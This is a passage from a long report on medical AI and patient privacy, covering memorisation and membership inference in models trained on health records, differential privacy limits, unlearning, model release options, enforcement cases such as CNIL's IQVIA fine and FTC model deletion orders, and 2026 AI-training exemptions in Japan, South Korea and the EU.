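A model that correctly predicts a patient's diagnosis may have learned general medical patterns rather than memorized that patient's record. To distinguish the two, Tonekaboni and colleagues took patient histories from MIMIC-IV, removed the codes for a sensitive condition, and gave EHRMamba2 part of what remained. They flagged a patient if the model generated the missing condition in more than 30% of its continuations of the history.

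Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody for a mental health condition. When it was also given the first 50 codes of each patient's history, it flagged 202 patients, 72% of whom had such a condition. The correctly flagged patients made up 11% of all those who had one.

Many of these guesses could be sound inferences. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which can be a sign of the infection. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The researchers found this suspicious because they saw no clue in the record. But alcohol is a well-known cause of falls, so the model could have learned the connection from other patients.

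Their next test changed only the patient's age. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably recognised an individual. In the two examples they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. The test takes little compute, but it can miss a model that recognises a patient by a rare combination of codes and ignores age. Training models with and without the patient is more reliable, but few developers will want to train 200 models to check one.

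Language models trained on doctors' notes provide clearer examples of leaks. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals with the identifiers deliberately left in. The model reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names, some of which may have been doctors' names.

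The researchers also counted how often the model repeated passages of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from the records. Given 500 tokens of input, it did so in 28% of cases. The original Llama 3, which had not been trained on these records, did so in 7%, presumably because hospital notes are full of stock phrases. So perhaps a quarter of the apparent copying did not come from memorising these records.

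Removing identifiers first would have prevented many, but not all, of the worst leaks. In a sample of 200 outputs that resembled the records, the team found 30 identifiers that its detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as addictions and family deaths. Stopping the training earlier would not have solved the problem either, because the model began copying much more several rounds before its diagnoses were most accurate.

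### When a patient comes back

Memorisation can also affect patients when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without patients' past records on their predictions for the same patients' later visits. Models trained on a patient's past records made predictions biased towards that patient's earlier state of health, and were more likely to miss a new condition. In one large collection of heart tracings, the effect on some predictions was still detectable more than 25 years after the last record used in training.

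The type of model made an enormous difference:

| Model trained on emergency department records | Past records with a detectable change | Later records with a detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 93.53% | 2.25% |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% |

The additional missed diagnoses were few and occurred in a simulation with no doctor involved. But the finding matters for the readmission project, because hospitals in the group would use the model on many of the patients whose records trained it. The model might underestimate the risk for a former patient who was healthy at her first visit. The company could reduce the problem by using logistic regression instead of a random forest, if the simpler model predicts well enough. It could not easily exempt the affected patients, since de-identification hides who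 they are.

### A mathematical limit on leaks

Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that no single person's data can change the result much. The developer typically limits how far each record can move the parameters at each step and adds random noise. The guarantee is:

**P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ**

Here M is the training procedure, D is the full dataset and D′ is the same dataset without one person's data. S is any set of possible results. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail.

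The formula limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that Ruth Adler was in the data. The left side is then the chance that the attacker reaches this conclusion when she was in the data, and P[M(D′) in S] is the chance when she wasn't. So the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ.

With δ close to zero and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

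| ε | Largest share of training patients an attacker could detect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | No limit |

At ε = 1, an attacker could detect at most about 2,700 of the million patients. At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing, and swapping D and D′ only lowers it to 99.97%. According to *DP-CARE*, a study of a mental health classifier, health applications typically use ε values between 1 and 8, so some offer a real guarantee at this false-positive rate and others almost none.

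These are worst-case limits that hold for any attacker, including one who has the model's parameters. Real attacks are usually much less successful. The choice of ε is therefore partly a judgement about how much unlikely risk to accept, and *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* describes it as a matter of policy.

It also matters whether the guarantee covers a record or a person. If a patient has eight admissions and the developer protects each one at ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient weakens to ε = 8. Knolle and colleagues found that when they protected single records of heart tracings at ε = 1, patients' past data still changed many later predictions. The effect almost disappeared when they protected whole patients, even at values of ε so high that the formula guarantees nothing.

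### What the protection costs

At ε = 1, the loss of accuracy on health data can be modest. *OCT-based optic neuropathy diagnosis using explainable and privacy-preserving machine learning* reports that two eye-scan classifiers' scores fell from 0.901 to 0.876 and from 0.914 to 0.896. In *Fed-XLM-R*, a system that sorts messages about mental health by urgency was right 88.3% of the time with privacy protection and 92% without it. At ε = 8, the loss was less than one percentage point, but most of the privacy guarantee was gone.

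Differential privacy works less well on small datasets, because each person makes up a larger share of the data and takes more noise to hide. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* tested it on asthma attacks in UK Biobank, using ε to measure privacy (lower is stronger). In the main analysis, accuracy held up until ε fell to about 0.25, but in a smaller matched group it began to change at ε = 1. *HIV-PrivFed* trained a model of HIV risk across several clinics and missed its target ε of between 1 and 8. With the same amount of noise, a clinic with 59 patients had an ε of 92.9, while one with 10,000 would have had 5.2.

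By that logic, with a million patients, differential privacy should reduce the readmission model's accuracy only slightly on average. The loss would mainly affect patients with rare conditions. A model can't learn a pattern shared by only five people unless those five influence it, and differential privacy limits that influence. These patients may also be the easiest for attackers to find, so the company would have to choose between protecting them well and predicting well for them.

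Few health care developers have faced this choice so far. Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such tools.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

Suppose the former patient who objects to commercial use asks the hospital group to remove her record after the company has finished training its model. Deleting the record from the database does not change the model. The company has three options.

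The only certain way to remove a patient's influence from a model is to retrain it without her record. This may take hours for a model trained on coded records but weeks for a large language model. To reduce the retraining needed, a developer can split the data among several smaller models and then retrain only the one that used her record, though this may reduce accuracy.

The second option is approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen her record. This costs less but is hard to verify. If a membership test no longer detects her record, the record may be gone or the test may be weak. Ordinary further training is not enough. When Li and colleagues trained Meditron, a medical language model, on new tasks, the overlap between what it had memorised before and after that training reached 87%. The memorised passages came from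 clinical guidelines and nobody was trying to remove them, so the result shows that memorised text can survive further training but doesn't measure how well unlearning works.

Finally, the company can keep the current model and leave her record out of the next version, much as UK Biobank leaves completed analyses unchanged. If the company retrains every year, her record could influence predictions for another year, and for longer in hospitals that don't install the update.

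All three options require someone to find her record. The hospital can find it if it has kept the list of codes, but nobody can find it in properly anonymised data. Stronger protection at the start therefore makes withdrawal harder later. Differential privacy partly makes up for this, because a model trained with a small ε for each patient would be nearly the same without her record. That reduces the risk to her privacy but does not address her objection to commercial use.

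### Releasing the weights or answering queries

The company could give each customer a copy of the model's weights, or keep the model on its own servers and let hospitals send queries.

| | Releasing the weights | Answering queries |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to extract data | Unlimited, and nobody sees them | The operator can limit and log them |
| Membership inference | Possible | Possible |
| Replacing the model after a withdrawal | Depends on every customer | The operator can do it at once |
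| New patients' data | Can stay in the hospital | Goes to the operator |
| Checks by independent researchers | Easy | Need the operator's cooperation |

Queries are safer overall because the operator keeps control, but they do not prevent membership inference. The attacks that Knolle and colleagues studied need only the model's prediction for the target record, and a request for that prediction looks like any other query. Returning "high risk" or "low risk" instead of an exact probability would give an attacker less information, but it would also give doctors less.

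Foresight's developers chose a third arrangement and kept the model in the secure environment, with no outside queries. That is the safest choice for the patients in the training data, but a hospital can't use such a model to decide whom to call after discharge. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model on a public website from one running inside a hospital, where fewer people can query it. The readmission model fits the second case, so selling its weights to hospitals under contract would be less risky than publishing them. But nobody can use a contract to recall a copy that has leaked, as UK Biobank found with its data.

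Average test results are a poor basis for choosing any of these arrangements. According to TUM (2026), the Munich university where Knolle works, the research team wants developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model, and to control access strictly.

### Current rules for letting models out

British secure environments now have some tools for checking models. In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a UK research project, published draft recommendations for releasing models, covering legal and ethical controls as well as technical tests. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, free software that extends the SACRO approach to trained models. One part warns researchers about risky training settings, and the other runs simulated attacks on the finished model. A checker can read the results as a table,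 but they cover only the attacks in the software, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted a simpler rule for human genomic data that researchers can use only with its approval. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats generative models trained on this data, including their parameters, as derived from the data. Researchers may train such models if NIH approves, but may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep a model when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project to keep using it. The notice presents these limits as temporary. Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for advice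 on preventing leaks while still encouraging innovation.

The NIH rule is easy to apply because nobody has to measure memorisation. But it treats a model with strong differential privacy the same as one that reproduces its training data. It also prevents other scientists from checking a model freely and requires researchers to destroy useful work. The notice covers only generative models, so it does not address classifiers like the ones Knolle and colleagues attacked.

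In Europe the main question is whether the model is anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous models. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 tells regulators to decide this case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is "insignificant". That likelihood is judged by the GDPR's usual test, which considers the means reasonably likely to be used.

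The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators should look at how the developer chose and reduced the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and which attacks it tested the model against. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. If the documents do not show that the measures worked, regulators may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted data from the model.

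Because the EDPB's test protects every person, an average score near 0.5 should not satisfy it. A developer would also need results for the most exposed patients, which can be very different from the average, as Knolle and colleagues show. The opinion lists membership inference as something to test but sets no numerical limit. It also leaves out the special rules for sensitive data, so it does not settle when a company may train on health records.

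American law has no comparable test for models. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest that evidence that a model reproduces patients' data could undermine a hospital's claim that it de-identified the data under HIPAA's list method, because the hospital might then know of a way to identify someone. How courts would apply this to a model is uncertain.

The EDPB also considered models that a company trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, another organisation should check how the developer obtained the data before using the model, and its use may be unlawful if it skips this check. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later use, so the unlawful training should not affect that use. A company that broke the law therefore has a strong incentive to claim that its model is anonymous, and a regulator considering whether to order the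 model's deletion may have to test that claim.

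## What regulators and courts did about misuse

A company that wrongly treats patients' records as anonymous may have to pay a fine, but it often keeps what it built with them. The table compares ten cases in which someone broke the law or a contract while reusing personal data. Some involve photos, messages or payment data, because regulators have rarely ordered the deletion of models trained on health data.

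| Case | Who brought it to light | Who faced a sanction | Penalty | Data or model recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS data recipients, to 2022 | Auditors, sometimes the recipient itself | Nobody lost access | None reported | None reported |
| Royal Free, 2017 | Journalists | The hospital trust | Undertaking, no fine | No |
| Scatter Lab (Iruda), 2021 | Users and journalists | The company | 103.3 million won ($93,000) | No model deletion order |
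| Everalbum, 2021 | Not stated | The company | No fine | Data and models |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Not stated | Both companies | $1.5 million | Data and any models |
| Cegedim Santé, 2024 | Regulator's inspection | The company | €800,000 | No |
| Kakao Pay, 2025 | Journalists | Sender, its partner and the recipient | 8.37 billion won ($5.8 million) in total | Model |
| OkCupid, 2026 | Journalists | The sender | No fine | Recipient says it deleted both |
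| IQVIA, 2026 | Television journalists | The company | €5 million | No |
| UK Biobank listings, 2026 | An anonymous researcher | The recipients | Access bans | Not verified |

I-MED and Dinerstein are missing because the Australian regulator found no breach and the American courts never decided whether there was one.

### Two French fines

Cegedim Santé sells software that about 25,000 French medical practices use for appointments, records and prescriptions. According to the regulator's decision, CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024), the company offered selected doctors a discount on the software if they joined an "observatory". It then extracted their patients' coded records and passed them to clients, who used them for studies and statistics. French law requires the CNIL's authorisation for most such uses of personal health data. Cegedim Santé had not asked for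 it because it considered the data anonymous.

The CNIL found that the data was only pseudonymised. Each patient of a given doctor kept the same code, so anyone with the data could follow that patient from visit to visit. The records also included year of birth, occupational category, diagnoses, prescriptions and sick leave. The regulator also objected that when a participating doctor looked up a patient's insurance claims for the past year, the software automatically copied them into the patient's file, and Cegedim Santé collected them too.

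In February 2026 France's highest administrative court upheld the €800,000 fine, along with fines of €800,000 and €200,000 on two other companies in the group, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation*. The court held that pseudonymised data counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant, for example because identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour (Conseil d'État, 2026). In this case, ordinary spreadsheet software was enough to identify people. Inside Privacy's *France's Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL's Standard on Anonymization* explains that it did not matter whether the companies had ever identified anyone. A company in France therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that documented re-identifications are rare.

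The collection continued after the fine. The CNIL's *Health data* (2024) explains that the regulator issued no compliance order because another company in the group had taken over responsibility for the data two months earlier. The doctors' records now went straight into that company's database. The CNIL also did not order clients to delete the data they had already received.

IQVIA, an American health data company, did have authorisation. Its French subsidiary ran two databases covering tens of millions of people, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors. After a television programme about the company in 2021, patients and associations complained and the CNIL inspected. The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports that none of the four pharmacies it checked had told customers that their data went to IQVIA. The company also gave patients no effective way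 to object to the use of their doctors' records. About 4,000 of the pharmacies had declined to share data, but the software extracted it anyway and a contractor was supposed to filter it out later, according to PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5m for health data warehouse breaches* (2026).

Late in the case, IQVIA cited the 2025 EU ruling on the comments sent to Deloitte to argue that its data was anonymous. The CNIL replied that IQVIA had designed the coding process, so it was not in the position of an outside recipient. The investigator also showed that information from an open Facebook group for people with a rare muscle disease was enough to single out a patient in the pharmacy database within minutes. The company building the readmission model could answer the first point because the hospital group would do the coding, but it would find the second harder to answer if its records included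 rare diseases and exact dates.

The €5 million fine that the CNIL imposed on IQVIA in May 2026 is the largest of 270 health care fines under the GDPR, according to Enforcement Tracker's *IQVIA OPERATIONS FRANCE*. It equals about a fifth of the French subsidiary's 2023 profit, but only about 0.04% of the IQVIA group's yearly revenue. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of revenue for the most serious breaches. The CNIL also gave IQVIA six months to fix the remaining problems, after which it would owe €10,000 a day, so a delay would have to last 500 days to cost as much as the fine. The CNIL did not order IQVIA to delete the records it had already collected.

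### Audits and access bans

In England, the national NHS body that supplies patient data also audits the organisations that receive it. In 2022 the BMJ, a medical journal, examined seven years of these audits and found that hundreds of organisations had breached their agreements. Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022) names the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Imperial College London among those with "high risk" breaches. In another case, local health commissioners let Virgin Care, a private provider, receive identifiable records without the required permission. None of the organisations lost access to patient data, according to IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patient's high-risk data, says BMJ*.

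The total is less alarming than it seems because it can include breaches that put nobody's privacy at risk. Under the definitions in NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits*, an organisation breaches its agreement if it keeps data at a different site from the one it named, even if that site is just as secure. The high-risk findings are more serious, and the lack of consequences for them needs a better explanation.

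NHS England can suspend an organisation's access to data, require it to destroy the data or report it to the Information Commissioner. It says it weighs these penalties against the effect on care, because withdrawing data can harm patients. That is reasonable for a hospital in the middle of a clinical trial, but less convincing for Harvey Walsh, a company that dealt in health information. Auditors found the company in breach of its contract in 2016, and medConfidential argues that their next report, in April 2017, revealed at least four apparent breaches of data protection law. The group says that no recipient has faced a lasting sanction, partly because the government failed to create the legal powers it promised in 2014.

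Researchers who misuse data are more likely to face a ban than a fine, because the organisation that supplies the data can impose a ban under its own contract, without persuading a regulator or proving a financial loss in court. UK Biobank, for example, banned the hospitals linked to the online listings. A ban is a serious threat to a university department that will need new data next year, but it also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong.

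The same ban does much less harm to a company that has already finished its model. If the hospital group cut off the readmission company's access to data after training, the company would lose the chance to update its product but could go on selling it. To stop the sales, the hospital group would need a contractual right to have the model withdrawn and would have to be willing to enforce it.

### Orders to delete a model

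The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has issued model deletion orders, which require companies to destroy models trained on unlawfully used data. Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The reasoning is that a company that deletes only the data can still profit from the model it trained.

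The Everalbum settlement of 2021 shows how such an order works. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking them and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to delete three things:

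- the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts, within 30 days
- the numerical descriptions of users' faces, unless the users expressly consented, within 90 days
- "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric data from Ever's users, also within 90 days

The words "in part" make the order very broad. If 10,000 of the million patients in the readmission project had been included unlawfully, an order with this wording would cover the whole model. The company could then retrain on the other 990,000. Retraining would be cheap for the readmission model but expensive for a large language model. How severe the remedy is therefore depends more on the cost of retraining than on how badly the company behaved.

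Everalbum paid no fine, because the FTC could not seek one for a first offence of this kind (Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*). It changed its name to Paravision and kept selling face recognition to businesses and governments. Paravision said in its compliance report that it had trained the technology it sold on other images, including public datasets and photos of consenting employees. If that is accurate, deletion took away the benefit of Ever's photos without closing the business.

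The FTC relied heavily on Everalbum's word. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a report after a year. The FTC could also demand records, interview staff who agreed, and pose as a customer. The published report has one sentence on the deletions, which confirms that the company sent the required statements on time. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes how a campaign group asked the FTC to publish the report, which might otherwise have stayed out of public view.

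The second settlement involved health data. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The app recorded their food intake, activity and weight. According to the FTC, the companies collected this data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. In March 2022 a court approved a settlement that required the companies to pay $1.5 million, delete the data unless parents agreed to let them keep it, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. But the order may not have destroyed any models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not accused the companies of training a model on the data, and nobody had identified one.

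South Korea went further in January 2025, when its regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that clearly existed. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, had sent Alipay its users' information without valid consent. Alipay used it to build and update the model, which estimated whether a customer had enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. The daily transfers lasted from 2019 to 2024 and covered about 40 million people, including Android users, who did not need the score. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and Apple but not Alipay, according to PIPC (2025). IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* contrasts this order with the milder outcome of the Iruda case.

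A Seoul court upheld the sanctions on Kakao Pay in June 2026 (Sung 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The judges ruled that users' consent to identity checks and billing did not cover this kind of score. Kakao Pay has appealed, and South Korea's financial regulator plans a separate fine of about 13 billion won (Edaily).

The latest American case ended in deletion without an order against the company that trained the models. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company that OkCupid's founders had invested in. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, without a fine. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. By then 12 years had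 passed, and Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, so it may already have had most of the benefit.

European regulators can order deletion too. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models lists it as a possible remedy, according to *What Happens If an AI Model Is Developed With Unlawfully Processed Personal Data* (Dissent, 2024).

### Are breaches rare or rarely found?

Penalties may be rare because most organisations respect the conditions of the exemptions they use, or because regulators seldom discover breaches. This record seems to fit either explanation.

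Thousands of research teams have used health records with few serious cases, which gives some support to the view that penalties are rare because researchers mostly behave well. But the NHS audits weaken that view. Auditors found hundreds of organisations in breach and none lost access, so a count of sanctions would have missed all of them.

The IQVIA inspection supports the same conclusion. None of the four partner pharmacies inspected had been informing their customers. If half of all the partner pharmacies had been doing so, the chance of finding none in a random sample of four would have been only one in sixteen. All four were in Paris and may not be typical, but the failure was probably common. IQVIA had held its authorisation for three years before anyone checked.

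People outside the regulators and the organisations involved exposed six of the ten cases in the table. This supports the second conclusion, though less strongly than it seems. Journalists look for large companies and shocking uses, so the cases they find reveal little about the thousands of ordinary projects they never examine. The delays are better evidence, since Kakao Pay sent data abroad every day for almost five years and OkCupid's transfer stayed out of the news for about as long. Some current misuse will presumably come to light in the 2030s.

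Mandatory reporting would only partly solve this, because an organisation can report a breach only if it knows that something went wrong. American health organisations must report breaches of patient data, and *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* counts 6,612 reports between October 2009 and December 2025 of breaches affecting at least 500 people. More than half involved hacking or other IT incidents. Cegedim Santé, however, maintained that its data was anonymous, so by its own account it had nothing to report.

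Random audits would provide the most useful evidence. An access body could select 100 projects at random each year and publish how many had broken their conditions and how seriously. The optimistic conclusion would look right if two had serious breaches, but would be untenable if 20 did. England's audits can't show how common breaches are if they mix routine checks with visits prompted by suspicion. A Belfast hospital trust, for example, was audited because it had disclosed in an application that it had shared trial participants' data with six organisations (NHS Digital).

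Comparing independent sources could also give a rough estimate of how many breaches nobody has found. Suppose auditors find 20 serious breaches and journalists find 10, five of which the auditors had already found. The auditors have then found half of the journalists' cases. If they have also found half of all cases, the total is about 40, and about 15 remain undiscovered. The method fails if auditors decide where to look based on journalists' stories, as they did with IQVIA after the television programme.

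Neither approach would easily catch a company that secretly trained a model on records it was supposed to use only for a study. An access body could add a few invented patients with very unusual histories to each dataset, then later test whether a suspect model had been trained on them. Models tend to retain unusual records, so this could work better than testing for an ordinary patient. The regulator would have to be able to query the model, and the invented patients would have to be too few to distort honest research.

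## The exemptions for AI training adopted or proposed in 2026

South Korea's new exemption for AI training requires someone to examine a project before it starts. Japan's has no such requirement, and the one the EU is negotiating would leave the first judgement to the developer. Examining projects beforehand matters because regulators find secret training late, if at all. The three exemptions also cover different data. A Japanese hospital group could probably give its records to the company building the readmission model. A Korean group could use its own records if it met strict conditions, and the EU's exemption would not cover the project.

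### Japan treats training as statistics

Act No. 56 of 2026 amends Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it a week later. The lawyer 渡邉 (2026), in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*, sums it up as opening the entrance and strengthening the exit, meaning that organisations get easier access to data but face heavier penalties for misusing it.

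The most important new exception is for "statistical creation". In *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, Nakazaki explains this as deriving trends or characteristics from large amounts of information in a way that leaves out information about individuals and poses little risk to their rights. It includes training AI models, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026).

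For this kind of work, the Act lifts the duty to get consent in two situations. An organisation may give personal data to a third party, and a developer may collect sensitive data that is already public, such as a blog about the writer's cancer. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) and Ochiai (2026), in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, describe the conditions for sharing data:

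- The work must be of a kind that the privacy commission's rules specify.
- The organisations must publish what they are doing with the data.
- The supplier and the recipient must sign a written agreement that limits the data to statistical use.
- The recipient may use the data only within the published scope.
- The recipient may not pass the data on.

Nobody has to approve the project in advance.

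Hospital records appear to qualify for the exception. According to 渡邉, the main dispute in the Diet was whether organisations should be able to obtain and share even medical histories without consent, with names and addresses attached. Public hospitals can probably use the exception too because, according to a September 2025 briefing for a Cabinet Office panel, the law's private-sector rules in principle also govern public bodies in medicine. Ochiai thinks the exception could be widely relied on for secondary use in medicine.

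Ochiai, who wrote about the bill in May, describes the exception for collecting sensitive data as limited to public information, while the exception for sharing personal data has no such limit. On a strict reading, the hospital group could send its records, but the company would need patients' consent to receive them. That would make the sharing rule nearly useless for health data and would not fit the debate in the Diet, so the commission's rules will probably let the company receive the records without consent. The sharing exception changes only data protection law, so the hospital group would still have to respect Japanese doctors' separate duty of secrecy under the criminal code.

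The exception is based on the idea that a model, like a statistic, draws on many people's data and describes none of them. This is a fair description of a simple readmission model but less so of a large one, since Knolle and colleagues found that, for some patients, an attacker could almost always detect that their data had been used in training. If the company's model had memorised Ruth Adler's record, the training would arguably not count as creating statistics, and selling the model might break the ban on passing data on. Unless the commission's rules require a test for memorisation, the company could sell the model without finding out whether it had memorised her record.

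### Japan's surcharge

Until now, Japan's privacy commission could not impose a financial penalty directly, and a company faced criminal penalties only if it ignored an order. The Act lets the commission impose a surcharge if a case meets five tests:

- The company broke one of a list of rules, which includes the conditions for statistical creation.
- It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
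- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
- The violation affects more than 1,000 people.

The surcharge equals what the company received, and the cabinet will decide how to calculate it. If the company sold a copy of the readmission records to an insurer for ¥30 million, it would have to pay about that much. But if the commission catches one such sale in five, the average surcharge per sale is ¥6 million, so a company that considered only the surcharge would still profit. The Act's heavier criminal penalties and the loss of customers may deter it more.

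The second and fifth tests leave gaps. A company that sold the records of 900 people with a rare disease would pay no surcharge, although such people are among the easiest to identify. And if the company used the records to improve another of its own products, it would have received no payment for the violation itself, so the commission would have to argue that later sales of the product count.

Patients would learn about the project only if they came across the published information, and adults could not simply refuse. PwC Legal Japan explains that people can normally make an organisation stop using or sharing their data only on certain grounds, such as a violation of the law or the organisation no longer needing the data. Once the new rules take effect, children under 16 will in principle not need such grounds, so a 15-year-old patient may be able to keep her record out of the model.

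The stronger criminal penalties apply from 17 January 2027. The exception and the surcharge will take effect on a date the cabinet has yet to set, no later than 17 July 2028. Much depends on the commission's rules, and both chambers of the Diet attached 14-point resolutions on how the government should apply the Act, according to 渡邉.

### South Korea requires approval first

South Korea's National Assembly passed its amendment on 20 August 2026. The amendment lets an organisation train AI on original records, including names and other identifiers, without asking the people concerned. The organisation must have collected the records lawfully and must get approval from the privacy commission. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, in February 2027 at the earliest.

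Published accounts disagree about the conditions. According to the commission's press release, PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), an organisation may use personal data if pseudonymised or anonymised data is inadequate "or" if AI development in the public interest requires it. Shin & Kim, a law firm that summarised the committee's version of the bill in May, lists the requirements as joint. So does BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), which describes the version that passed. Under Article 28-12(1), an applicant must meet all three:

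1. Developing the technology with anonymised or pseudonymised data would be difficult.
2. The organisation has safeguards that meet standards set by presidential decree, such as a secure processing environment.
3. The purpose includes the public interest, social benefit, or protecting the people concerned or others, and the risk of unfairly harming anyone's interests is clearly low.

The bill therefore requires all the conditions to be met. The "or" in the law is inside the third condition, between the public interest and the other permitted purposes. The press release is an unofficial translation, which may explain the mistake.

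The hospital group would probably fail the first condition. It must show that coded records would not be enough, but Google and its university partners have already trained a readmission model on records without names. If the conditions were alternatives, the group could use named records by arguing that preventing readmissions is in the public interest. Korea's older rule on pseudonymised data suits the project better. The amendment would be more useful for a model that reads scans or doctors' notes because, as BKL explains, removing identities from images, audio and text can ruin them for training.

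The amendment also covers only an organisation's use of its own data. An organisation needs a separate legal basis to pass records to someone else or collect new ones. The hospital group itself would therefore have to apply, and perhaps hire the company as a contractor.

If a project involves sensitive data or poses other risks that a decree will define, the applicant must first submit a risk assessment. BKL expects this to cover matters such as identification and discrimination. The commission then decides which of these rules to lift for the project:

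- the limits on using and sharing data beyond its original purpose
- the duties to tell people where the organisation got their data and how it uses it
- the special protection of sensitive data and identity numbers
- the limits on cameras and similar devices
- the rules on outsourcing data processing abroad

A parliamentary committee added wording clarifying that approval does not automatically lift them all. The commission may also attach conditions. It must publish the applicant's name, the main points it considered and a summary of any risk assessment. The organisation must describe the use in its privacy policy. Projects that closely resemble an approved one may go through a shorter procedure.

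The list does not include the right to make an organisation suspend processing. The SK Telecom customers could not use that right to stop pseudonymisation, but training on original records is a different act, so a patient might be able to stop it, though no court has tested this. If the right does apply, Korean patients would have more control over records with their names than over coded ones.

The commission must halt all processing if the applicant obtained approval dishonestly, stops meeting the requirements, or fails to start within six months without good reason. A halt does more to protect records than to reverse training, since the company may have finished the model by then. But the commission has at least one precedent for going further, because it ordered Alipay to destroy a model in 2025.

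Four South Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, opposed the original bills in April 2025. They objected that developing technology and improving performance were far too broad as purposes, and that the bills gave people no rights or remedies. The final text limits the purposes somewhat, but "social benefit" can still be read broadly, and the amendment adds no individual right to refuse.

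Min's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* makes a different objection, that the law moves the decision from accountable organisations to the regulator and does not settle who supervises the regulator. The concern is reasonable because the commission also wants the exemption to succeed. Its chair, Kyung Hee Song, welcomed the amendment partly because AI development contributes to national competitiveness. Publishing each approval partly answers Min's objection, since outsiders could see how often the commission refuses and whether its reasons are consistent. GPs had no such list of approvals when researchers trained Foresight on their patients' records.

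### How the EU's exemption changed

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using any personal data and a further exception for sensitive data. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, addressed the two requirements separately. Article 88c confirmed that developers could rely on their legitimate interests, and Article 9(2)(k) added an exception for sensitive data. Member state governments then changed both provisions in the Council of the EU:

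| | Sensitive data, Article 9(2)(k) | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Exception for developing and operating AI, with a duty to avoid and remove such data | Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object |
| Council draft, April 2026 | Only incidental and residual data | Article deleted |
| Council mandate, October 2026 | Only incidental and residual data, with a duty to delete or shield it | Article 88bis, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object |

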